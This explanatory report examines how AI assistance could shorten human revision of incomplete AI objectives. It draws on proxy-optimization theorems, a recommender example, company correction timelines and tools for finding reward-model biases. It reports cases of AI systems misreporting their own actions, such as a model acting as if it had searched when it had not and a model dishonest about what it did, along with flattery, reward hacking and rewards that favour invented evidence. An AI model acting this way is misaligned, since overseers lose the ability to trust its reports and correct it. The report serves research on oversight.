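# Using AI assistance to speed up human revision of AI objectives

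## Incomplete objectives and the time limit on correcting them

An AI system's objective is whatever people train it or tell it to pursue, such as a reward signal, a scoring rubric, a written specification or an instruction. Objectives almost always leave out things that people care about (neglected attributes). A system that pursues an incomplete objective hard enough can damage what the objective omits, and may do so before anyone notices and changes the objective. One proposed remedy is to have other AI systems help with the correction. They would flag neglected attributes, summarize harms, draft new rules and test repairs, while people would still make the decisions.

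The optimizer is the AI system or training process that pushes the objective upward. The overseer is the person or team with authority to change the objective or stop the system, and an assistant is a separate AI system that helps the overseer. The revision loop is the cycle in which the overseer notices a problem, diagnoses it, drafts a change (an amendment), tests it, approves it, puts it into force, and starts again when the next problem appears. The revision interval is the time between one change taking effect and the next. The case for AI assistance rests largely on the worry that this interval is too long.

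### What an objective looks like in practice

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains and operates a company's software. Its designers could reward it for the number of unit tests (short automatic checks on one piece of code) it passes. They could use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which collects people's choices between pairs of outputs, trains a neural network to predict them, and uses the predictions as the score. They could also derive the reward from a written set of principles, called a "constitution", or combine all of these. The company wants software that serves its business for years without nasty surprises, and none of these scores measures that. Each is a proxy objective, which stands in for what people want and covers part of it.

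A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), puts the same point in symbols. Developers want a high value of $r^*(x,y)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the system's output, but nobody can observe $r^*$. Training therefore maximizes a stand-in, $\tilde r(x,y)$, that developers build from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or checking programs. Early in training, a high $\tilde r$ does correspond to real quality, which is partly why the gap is easy to miss. Reward hacking begins when further optimization raises $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software engineering, points out that this can happen without any bad intent on the system's part.

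Economists have long argued that contracts are routinely incomplete because drafting is costly, people make errors and some terms are impossible to enforce. Designers of AI systems face versions of all three problems when they try to write a complete objective. Marklund and colleagues add that a proxy can carry no more information about people's preferences than the designers put into it, as data or as text. Under the conditions of their theorems, a safe objective for a very capable system would need an impractically large amount of this information. Some of what people want is also lost when it is converted into an objective. Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, describe how this happens in image generators. Users express a wish through a prompt, a click or a rating, and developers then turn those signals into a score with fixed weights on qualities like aesthetics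 and realism, although the importance of each quality changes from one task to the next.

The gap probably widens as systems gain tools. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model work whose quality has many dimensions, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that an agent with limited effort, whose behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation, puts too little effort into the unevaluated dimensions. They also assume that each tool adds a dimension (did the agent use it correctly?) and that some fraction of tool pairs each add another (did the output of one suit the other?). If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools at least 210. If evaluation resources grow only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of quality they cover shrinks toward zero. This result assumes that each dimension takes separate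 resources to evaluate. One end-to-end test might well cover many pairs at once, so the share may not fall that far in practice, though it still seems likely to shrink.

Developers respond by revising their objectives. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a target for training and evaluation, and does not claim that the models already meet it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says it "will continue to evolve" with use and feedback. An amendment might add a rule to such a document, add an item to a scoring rubric, or remove a reward that the optimizer has learned to exploit.

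This record of patching is the best reason for calm. Marklund and colleagues note that most documented cases of reward hacking were benign and that designers could typically fix them by modifying the objective. Their theorems about catastrophe concern an objective that stays unchanged while the system pursuing it becomes extremely capable. A lot therefore depends on whether designers correct the objective in time, and the trend is unfavourable. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* observes that agents iterate "orders of magnitude faster than humans" and that deployment at scale spreads the resulting failures quickly.

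### A model of the damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built the model that makes "in time" precise. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute people care about. Higher is better for every attribute, and each has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall. Two functions act on the state:

- $U(s)$ is people's utility, which rises with every attribute.
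- $C(s)$ measures how much the state costs in resources, and it too rises with every attribute. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.

People cannot write $U$ down in full, so they give the optimizer a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. The model treats the optimizer as a black box, assuming only that it moves through feasible states and eventually drives $\tilde U$ to its maximum, or upward without limit if there is no maximum.

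Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the process converges, every neglected attribute ends at its floor. This is because if a neglected attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes would raise $\tilde U$, so the process would not have reached its maximum. The outcome is not necessarily disastrous, since the floor might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might be worth it.

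Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is disastrous. For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. If this condition holds, then for any level $u$, however low, any continuous increasing proxy over fewer than $L$ attributes, and any neglected attribute $k$, there is a threshold such that optimization eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or lower if the floor $b_k$ is below that threshold. If the condition fails, this harm is not guaranteed for some choice of proxy and route.

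Diminishing returns are enough to produce the condition, and the paper expresses them through a quantity called sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The sensitivity of attribute $i$ is the utility people gain per unit of resource moved into it, or lose per unit moved out. Theorem 2 applies if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms, and the cost per unit never becomes negligible.

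In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion that optimizing a proxy always ends in harm. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough. Suppose two attributes have utility $x + y$, floors at zero and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Starting from $(2, 2)$, where utility is 4, the optimizer ends near $(4.25, 0)$, where utility is slightly higher. Starting from $(3, 3)$, it ends at the same point, where utility is well below the initial 6. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

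The replacement he offers, Actual Balance, is easier to check. It is the condition that some neglected attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing, whatever the shape of $U$ further out. The condition seems to hold in many real situations, and neither objection defeats it.

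All of these results concern the long run. None of them gives a date, and an overseer who means to step in needs one.

### How fast the overseer has to be

The paper therefore lets the human intervene every $\delta$ units of time, where $\delta$ is the revision interval discussed above. Each time, the human looks at the state and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off.

Without further assumptions, this does not help. By Proposition 3, the best worst-case policy is to switch off immediately, for a gain of zero. A black-box optimizer might increase an attribute included in the proxy by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while reducing an omitted one by $1/\varepsilon$. The proxy still goes up, and for any positive interval between checks, there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make people worse off before the first check.

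To avoid this problem, the paper assumes an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute left out of its objective only to the extent that the freed resources go to an attribute the objective includes. An efficient video recommender would not wreck the diversity of its content for no gain, but it could still do so to get more clicks.

Theorem 3 shows that the answer changes when moves are efficient. The human should put the $J$ attributes with the highest current sensitivities into the proxy and value them as $U$ would with everything else held at its present level. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy then also raises true utility, because every trade there takes resources from something people care less about at the margin and gives them to something they care about more. As the trades go on, the sensitivities converge, and outside the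 neighbourhood the ranking can flip.

Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on how far the state can move between checks. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on how fast the optimizer moves the state, so that the state moves at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between two checks. If every state within that distance lies inside the safe neighbourhood, improvement is guaranteed, and the human can repeat the procedure from the new state until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. Because the condition depends on the product of speed and interval, an optimizer that runs twice as fast needs checks twice as often.

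### The recommender, week by week

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space, and no attribute can be negative. This report adds the starting state and weekly pace for illustration.

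Suppose the recommender starts with revenue at 1, engagement at 5, diversity at 5 and well-being at 7. The squares total 100 and utility is 18. The proxy is revenue alone, the easiest of the four to measure. Revenue rises by 1 a week, and the optimizer offsets each increase by lowering well-being first, then engagement and diversity equally.

| Week | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
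|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6.78 | 18.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6.40 | 19.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3.74 | 19.74 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 | 16.49 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 0 | 15.16 |

An overseer who steps in after three weeks has gained 1.83, while one who does so after eight weeks has lost 2.84. After a ninth week, revenue would be at 10 and everything else at zero.

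Revenue was the right proxy at first. In this example the sensitivity of an attribute is $1/(2s_i)$, so the starting sensitivities are 0.5 for revenue, 0.1 for engagement and diversity, and about 0.07 for well-being, which makes it worthwhile to move resources from well-being to revenue. By week 4 all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and the total value is 20, the highest the budget allows. By week 6 the sensitivity is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for well-being, but the optimizer is still moving resources from well-being to revenue.

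Well-being falls by only 0.22 in the first week but by 2.74 in the sixth, while revenue rises at a constant rate. A team watching for a sharp drop in well-being would see one only after the best time to act had passed.

The safe interval also shrinks as utility rises. From the starting state, utility stays above 18 for six weeks. From the week 3 state, with revenue still as the proxy, it stays above 19.83 for only about 1.8 more weeks. A team that checks every three weeks and keeps the same proxy at its first check would find the entire gain gone in week 6. To avoid this, it has to check sooner, change the objective or stop the system around week 4.

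Proposition 4 has to hold for every efficient route, and the table shows only one. If the optimizer had raised revenue by reducing only engagement, utility in week 4 would be 18 instead of 20. An overseer who cannot predict which attribute the optimizer will reduce can initially count on less than four weeks, so a three-week interval is safe and a five-week one is risky. If the optimizer works twice as fast, even the three-week interval is unsafe. On the route in the table, revenue then reaches 7 by the first check, and utility is back at 18.

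Neth's condition also holds here. If any of the other three attributes is zero, the highest value possible from the remaining attributes is about 17.3, below the initial 18. Leaving the recommender to pursue its revenue target uncorrected must therefore end worse than it started, although the floor at zero keeps the damage finite.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The overseer in the model sees the whole state at every check, including the attributes missing from the proxy. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure, which is why it would be missing from a real objective. Neth argues that someone who could measure every attribute would have little reason to use a proxy.

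The overseer also has to know the sensitivities, that is, how utility responds to each attribute in the present state. As Neth says, that requires measuring true utility. He considers a much less demanding rule: run the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and build a better proxy. In the recommender, this rule would stop the optimizer just after week 4, close to the best outcome. But the overseer has to detect the decline promptly and reliably. Effects can arrive late, and a decline can have causes unrelated to the optimizer. If the overseer notices the downturn three weeks after it begins, the optimizer stops in week 7, with utility at 16.49.

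Revision in the model is also instantaneous, so the new proxy takes effect as soon as the human has looked and decided. Real teams need time to diagnose, draft, test and approve a change, and meanwhile the optimizer keeps optimizing the old proxy. An overseer who reads the recommender's state correctly in week 3 but needs three more weeks to get a change into production gets the same results as if the interval were six weeks.

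In the model, every loss can be reversed. After week 8, the overseer could add well-being to the proxy, and the optimizer would restore it at the current tradeoff rate. But a community whose members have left may not come back, whatever the recommender does. If some losses are irreversible, a missed check can do permanent harm, so the intervals between checks have to be shorter than those calculated above. The model also requires that the optimizer not interfere with the revision channel, a condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state explicitly.

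A longer list of attributes does not remove the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that can agree with people almost everywhere. In their railway example, an agent sets two switches at a junction, which gives four possible configurations. The agent values three of them as the operators do but gives the top score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Enough optimization makes the crash nearly certain. They also find conditions under which a proxy that responds to every attribute people care about can still be catastrophic. These existence results show that such proxies can pass a given alignment check, but not how often training would produce one.

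### What an assistant could change

Within the model, AI assistance has three places to act.

AI assistance can most obviously shorten the revision interval. If help with noticing, diagnosing, drafting and testing cuts the recommender's interval from eight weeks to three, a loss of 2.84 becomes a gain of 1.83 with the same objective and the same optimizer. The limit applies to speed times interval, so slowing the optimizer would have the same effect. Cross and colleagues favour that approach and recommend designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose from among the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best. Marklund and colleagues likewise find that constraining capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still yield something valuable. A developer under pressure to ship may find a shorter interval easier to accept than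 a slower optimizer.

An assistant could also help the objective cover more attributes. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the attributes it covers and nobody ever intervenes. The recommender's final utility is then 10 with one attribute covered, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Even with three covered, utility ends below its initial value of 18, so partial coverage delays the need for revision but does not remove it. The assistant also cannot help cover an attribute that it never reports.

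The remaining factor is which attributes to include. An objective can hold only a limited number, because raters tire and every extra measurement costs money. If there is room for one attribute at the start, choosing revenue raises utility from the first day, whereas a week of raising well-being by 1, at the expense of engagement and diversity, lowers utility from 18 to about 17.4. The best choice can also change from one interval to the next. Proposition 5 describes the ideal case, where each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the optimizer holds all the others constant. Repeated revision then converges to the best feasible state. In the recommender, the optimizer would trade revenue against well-being with engagement and diversity held constant, and the trade stops by itself at 5 each. An assistant would only have to identify the most sensitive attribute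 correctly if the objective has room for one, but with room for more, the overseer also needs the exchange rates between the included attributes.

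## The steps of a revision and how much time AI could save

The revision interval is the sum of the delays from the six steps of the revision loop: noticing, diagnosing, drafting, testing, approving and putting into force. Help that shortens one step does not shorten the others. Noticing lasts from when an objective starts to do damage until someone with authority accepts that there is a problem worth working on. Diagnosing ends when the team knows which part of the objective is responsible. Putting into force lasts from approval until the optimizer pursues the new objective. This can take minutes for a new line of instructions, while a changed reward may need a new training run.

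Teams do not always follow this order. They can, for example, switch a system off first and diagnose it later.

### OpenAI's goblins

One of the best-documented recent corrections dealt with a trivial problem. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could select.

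| Date | Step | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Noticing | Users complain that GPT-5.1 is overfamiliar, and OpenAI checks its verbal tics. A safety researcher asks for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be in the check. Use of "goblin" is up 175% since the launch and "gremlin" 52%. | People |
| November to March | Noticing | The rise does not look alarming, and the habit grows over later releases. | Nobody |
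| March 2026 | Noticing | Users and staff see a bigger jump with GPT-5.4. | People |
| March 2026 | Diagnosing | Staff find that "Nerdy" accounts for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. | People |
| No date given | Diagnosing | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helps compare training outputs with and without the words. The "Nerdy" reward favours the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. | AI, working for staff |
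| Mid-March 2026 | Putting into force | OpenAI retires the personality. | People |
| No date given | Putting into force | OpenAI removes the reward and filters creature words out of its training data. | People |
| By late April 2026 | Stopgap | GPT-5.5, in training since before OpenAI found the cause, has the habit too. Staff notice it in testing and add an instruction against it. | People |

Codex is the only AI system OpenAI credits with part of the work. Staff may have used others without mentioning it.

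The staff already suspected the "Nerdy" personality before they used Codex. The figures for "Nerdy" mean that the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under that personality as elsewhere. However, the personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained the difference without any fault in training. Codex helped separate the two explanations by comparing the scores of outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. One reward consistently gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. Making this comparison across many datasets is tedious, and it suits an AI system well.

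A third of the "goblin" mentions still came from outside "Nerdy", where that reward did not apply. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the "Nerdy" prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit had spread beyond "Nerdy". OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become training examples and reinforce the habit. The longer such a reward stays in place, the more there is to clean up afterwards. Deleting the reward could not remove the creature words already in the training data, so OpenAI had to filter the data as well.

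Noticing the problem took the most time. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November, but about four months passed before a second analysis revealed the cause. Linking the words to "Nerdy" took weeks at most, if that link is what led OpenAI to retire the personality in mid-March. Codex shortened part of the diagnosis, but OpenAI does not report how long the comparison took or how long it would have taken by hand. Codex perhaps saved days or weeks in a correction that took months. A similar comparison in November might have kept the reward out of GPT-5.5's training, but nobody had a strong reason to ask for one.

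Applying the fix was also slow. GPT-5.5 never offered the "Nerdy" personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Only a later model could be trained without the reward from the start. For Codex, OpenAI fell back on an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. The instruction bars mention of goblins, pigeons and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It was quick to write and apply, but it only suppresses a habit the model still has.

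### What slowed other corrections

Companies have published timelines for several other corrections, and most of those corrections were much faster. Some involved instructions or product settings instead of rewards, but the steps are the same.

| Correction | Time from release to fix | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 5 days | Noticing, about 3 days |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Probably noticing, overnight |
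| Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Deciding to act on complaints |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Noticing and diagnosing |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | 4 days | Finding a test that showed the harm |

The GPT-4o case is the closest to the problem of an incomplete objective. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

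OpenAI made a quick fix within days, while it was still working out what had gone wrong, as it was on 2 May. A lasting improvement took more than three months. In late August, OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5, which it had launched that month, was substantially better on sycophancy.

The first warning came before the release, when some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model's evaluation results were good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, so faster drafting would have saved no time. An AI system that flagged the same problem might have helped, but only if the people deciding on the launch had given its warning more weight than they gave the testers'.

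The harm was obvious when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began to post antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the replies began after an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought back old instructions. Staff noticed the next morning, and disabled the chatbot when the update had been live for 16 hours. They ran experiments, such as removing parts of the instructions, and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including an instruction to keep replies engaging. Any time they spent looking for the cause after disabling the chatbot did not add to the harm.

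Anthropic took weeks to identify the causes of subtler damage to its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the tool worse in different ways and at different times. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from normal feedback, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

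On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to cut delays. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April. The facts were available early, but deciding how much intelligence to give up for speed took a month, and it is hard to see how an AI assistant could have settled that.

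AI might have saved more time on the second fault, a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the surrounding code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result comes from a single bug and in hindsight, since Anthropic had fixed the bug six days before it released Opus 4.7. Still, a reviewer that caught the bug before the faulty code was released would have saved all 15 days.

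The third change, an instruction that limited the length of the model's messages, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one line of the system prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place. The company withdrew the instruction in its next release, four days after introducing it. If Anthropic had run the broader evaluations before introducing the instruction, users would not have seen the problem.

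In September 2026, OpenAI caught a problem with a model before release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the October launch, which kept the public from being exposed to the model, but cancelling a launch does not by itself fix the objective.

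Companies chose to write up these cases and could not report problems that nobody noticed, so the real delays in noticing are probably longer. More timelines may follow, since OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

### Noticing before release

An AI system could in principle find a problem before any user encounters it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested one way of doing this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders estimated how common each known kind would be after release.

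In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The forecasts could also be far off. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An overseer who relied on the forecast would have given the problem too low a priority.

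The goblins also began to spread with GPT-5.1. Yet Williams and colleagues name calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT from August 2025 to March 2026, the period they studied. The goblins probably did not count as misalignment because they looked like a harmless habit of style. An audit can save months only on the problems it looks for.

AI systems can also search conversations for problems after a model is released. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to work out whether the model had caused it. The judges noticed and diagnosed problems in one pass over millions of conversations, and more capable models made better judges. The study did not measure how much sooner the judges found a problem than staff would have.

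### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

Suppose that a revision takes 60 days: 30 for noticing, 10 for diagnosing, 5 for drafting, 5 for approving, and 10 for testing and retraining. These figures are illustrative. If an assistant makes some of the steps $k$ times faster, the new interval is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{unassisted}} + \frac{T_{\text{assisted}}}{k}$$

where $T_{\text{assisted}}$ is the original length of the steps it helps with and $T_{\text{unassisted}}$ is the length of the rest. Programmers know this relation as Amdahl's law.

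| Steps the assistant speeds up | Days left | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| Drafting, ten times | 55.5 | 1.1 times |
| Diagnosing, ten times | 51 | 1.2 times |
| Noticing, ten times | 33 | 1.8 times |
| Noticing, diagnosing and drafting, ten times | 19.5 | 3.1 times |
| Noticing, diagnosing and drafting, without limit | 15 | 4 times |

Making the first three steps ten times faster cuts them from 45 days to 4.5. The other 15 days remain, so the whole cycle becomes about 3.1 times faster. Even if AI made those three steps instant, the cycle would be only 4 times faster. OpenAI has claimed that AI can cut changes to content policy from months to hours. In this example, making only the drafting instant would save five of the 60 days.

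A faster optimizer can also offset the gain from faster revision. Under Proposition 4, described earlier, safety depends on the optimizer's speed multiplied by the revision interval. If the progress that produced the assistant also makes the optimizer four times faster, the product rises from $1 \times 60 = 60$ to $4 \times 19.5 = 78$. The overseer is then worse off than before, despite revising the objective about three times as often. Without the assistant the product would be 240, so the assistant still helps. To end up better off than before, the overseer also has to shorten the last 15 days. Halving them would bring the interval to 12 days and the product to 48.

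This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a faster optimizer also makes its damage visible sooner. If noticing took a quarter of the time, the assisted interval would be 17.25 days and the product 69, which is still worse than 60.

The goblin case suggests a larger error in the other direction. Ten days for testing and retraining assumes that a new training run can start as soon as the amendment is ready, but in that case OpenAI's next model was already in training. If the amendment has to wait another 60 days for the next run, the cycle takes 120 days without the assistant and 79.5 with it, which is only 1.5 times as fast. A wait of that length is plausible, because the four deployments that Williams and colleagues studied came about ten weeks apart on average.

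Stopping the optimizer affects the total damage more than any of this. If the overseer can switch the system off or restore an earlier version as soon as the problem is clear, damage accumulates only until the overseer notices it. In the example, noticing takes 30 days without the assistant and 3 with it. Even if the optimizer is four times faster in the case with the assistant, the product of speed and time falls from 30 to 12. The GPT-4o and Grok teams could do this because they had a recent version to return to or could manage with the system turned off. The goblin habit had grown over several releases, and going back to a version without it would have meant giving up months of other improvements.

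## Flagging attributes the objective leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that researchers found most of the recent cases of reward hacking by attacking or probing finished models. An assistant that flagged a neglected attribute while the objective was still a draft would remove much of the delay in noticing the problem, which was the slowest step in several of the corrections above. Some tools for this examine the reward itself, while others examine a trained model's behaviour or the written rules behind it.

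When experimenters plant flaws for a tool to find, they know what it should catch and can calculate its recall, the share of existing flaws that it catches. Finding a flaw nobody knew about is better evidence that the tool would help an overseer, but the experimenters can't tell how many others it missed.

### Contrasting the reward with and without an attribute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a network called a reward model to score answers. To check whether a reward model favours some attribute, an experimenter can compare its scores for two versions of an answer, one with the attribute and one without. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes such a test for the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar answers with and without the word for 1,000 prompts. The reward model's average score was 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for answers without it, and the version with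 the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models gave lower average scores to the answers with the word, so the word probably did not make the answers better. The experimenters chose the word in advance, so this test could only confirm or reject an existing suspicion.

A language model can supply the suspicions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that needs only a set of prompts and access to the reward model's scores:

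1. Several open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention bias, because the researchers did not want it to repeat biases it had read about in training.
3. Another model rewrites answers to produce versions with and without each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
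4. The search keeps the attributes that raise the reward most and that a judge likes least. A language model proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. The search measures the effect of an attribute $A$ on the reward $r$ as

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions with and without the attribute. It also measures $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

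Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a public ranking of reward models. The search produced 17 candidate flaws across 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on prompts it had not used. Nobody had planted these flaws. One surprising flaw was that when users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between the words.

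| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% of pairs |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

One of the sampled answers contained a typo, which led the language model to propose typing errors as an attribute. The reward model penalized typing errors, so this attribute was not a bias, but two rounds of variations on it led to one that was. The search might well have missed that bias if the answer had not contained a typo.

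More worryingly, for questions about events that never happened, the search flagged answers that included an uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested made-up details in general and found that they raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. Training a model on this reward could teach it to invent evidence.

Some biases appear only on certain kinds of prompts. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by 2.30 on how-to questions, but by 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. An overseer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the reward model had no preference for lists.

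When a model rewrites an answer to be more cheerful, it may also make it longer, and the change in score then reflects both. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the new answer to reverse the change, then comparing the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. Both rewrites have side effects, which roughly cancel. Wang and colleagues also compare two rewrites, and they use rewriting models from three companies so that the result is less likely to be due to the quirks of one model.

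Most proposals that a language model makes in this way are probably wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They ran two tests on each explanation. Adding the attribute it named to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the attribute from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such tests, and these models' explanations passed 38–48% of the time. Some failures may be due to poor edits rather than wrong explanations. But passing on one pair of answers is also weak evidence, because edits that moved the scores up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. An overseer should check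 the average effect over many prompts before acting on an explanation.

Well-known flaws also persist. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found two new problems: the scores depended on the order of the answers and on the styles of particular models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models and traced differences in their values to the language models they started from. The experimenters planted none of these flaws. A team would not find the cause of an inherited bias by searching only its own human ratings.

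The rule that Wang and colleagues use also has a gap when applied to this report's recommender, whose objective was revenue alone. If two feeds earn the same revenue but one is better for community well-being, the objective scores them equally, so $R(A) = 0$, and a search for attributes with $R(A) > 0$ would miss well-being. To catch it, the search would have to report attributes that people prefer but the reward leaves out, those with $J(A) > 0.5$ and $R(A)$ near zero. This would require no new measurements, but the list would be long because any reward leaves out many things that people mildly like, and someone would have to rank them by sensitivity.

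The contrast also works on a finished model's decisions if the input is changed instead of the output. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model proposed factors that might matter, based on 30 example cases. The search then added or removed each factor in the case files and checked whether more decisions changed in one direction than chance would explain. It reported a factor only if the model's written reasoning rarely cited it. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

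The search rediscovered biases about gender and race that people had found by hand. It also found several that the manual work had not covered, including biases about Spanish fluency and formal writing. Nobody had planted any of them. The effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported biases. The proposing model is given only those 30 cases, without the decisions, so it can miss any factor that does not look relevant from the text of the cases.

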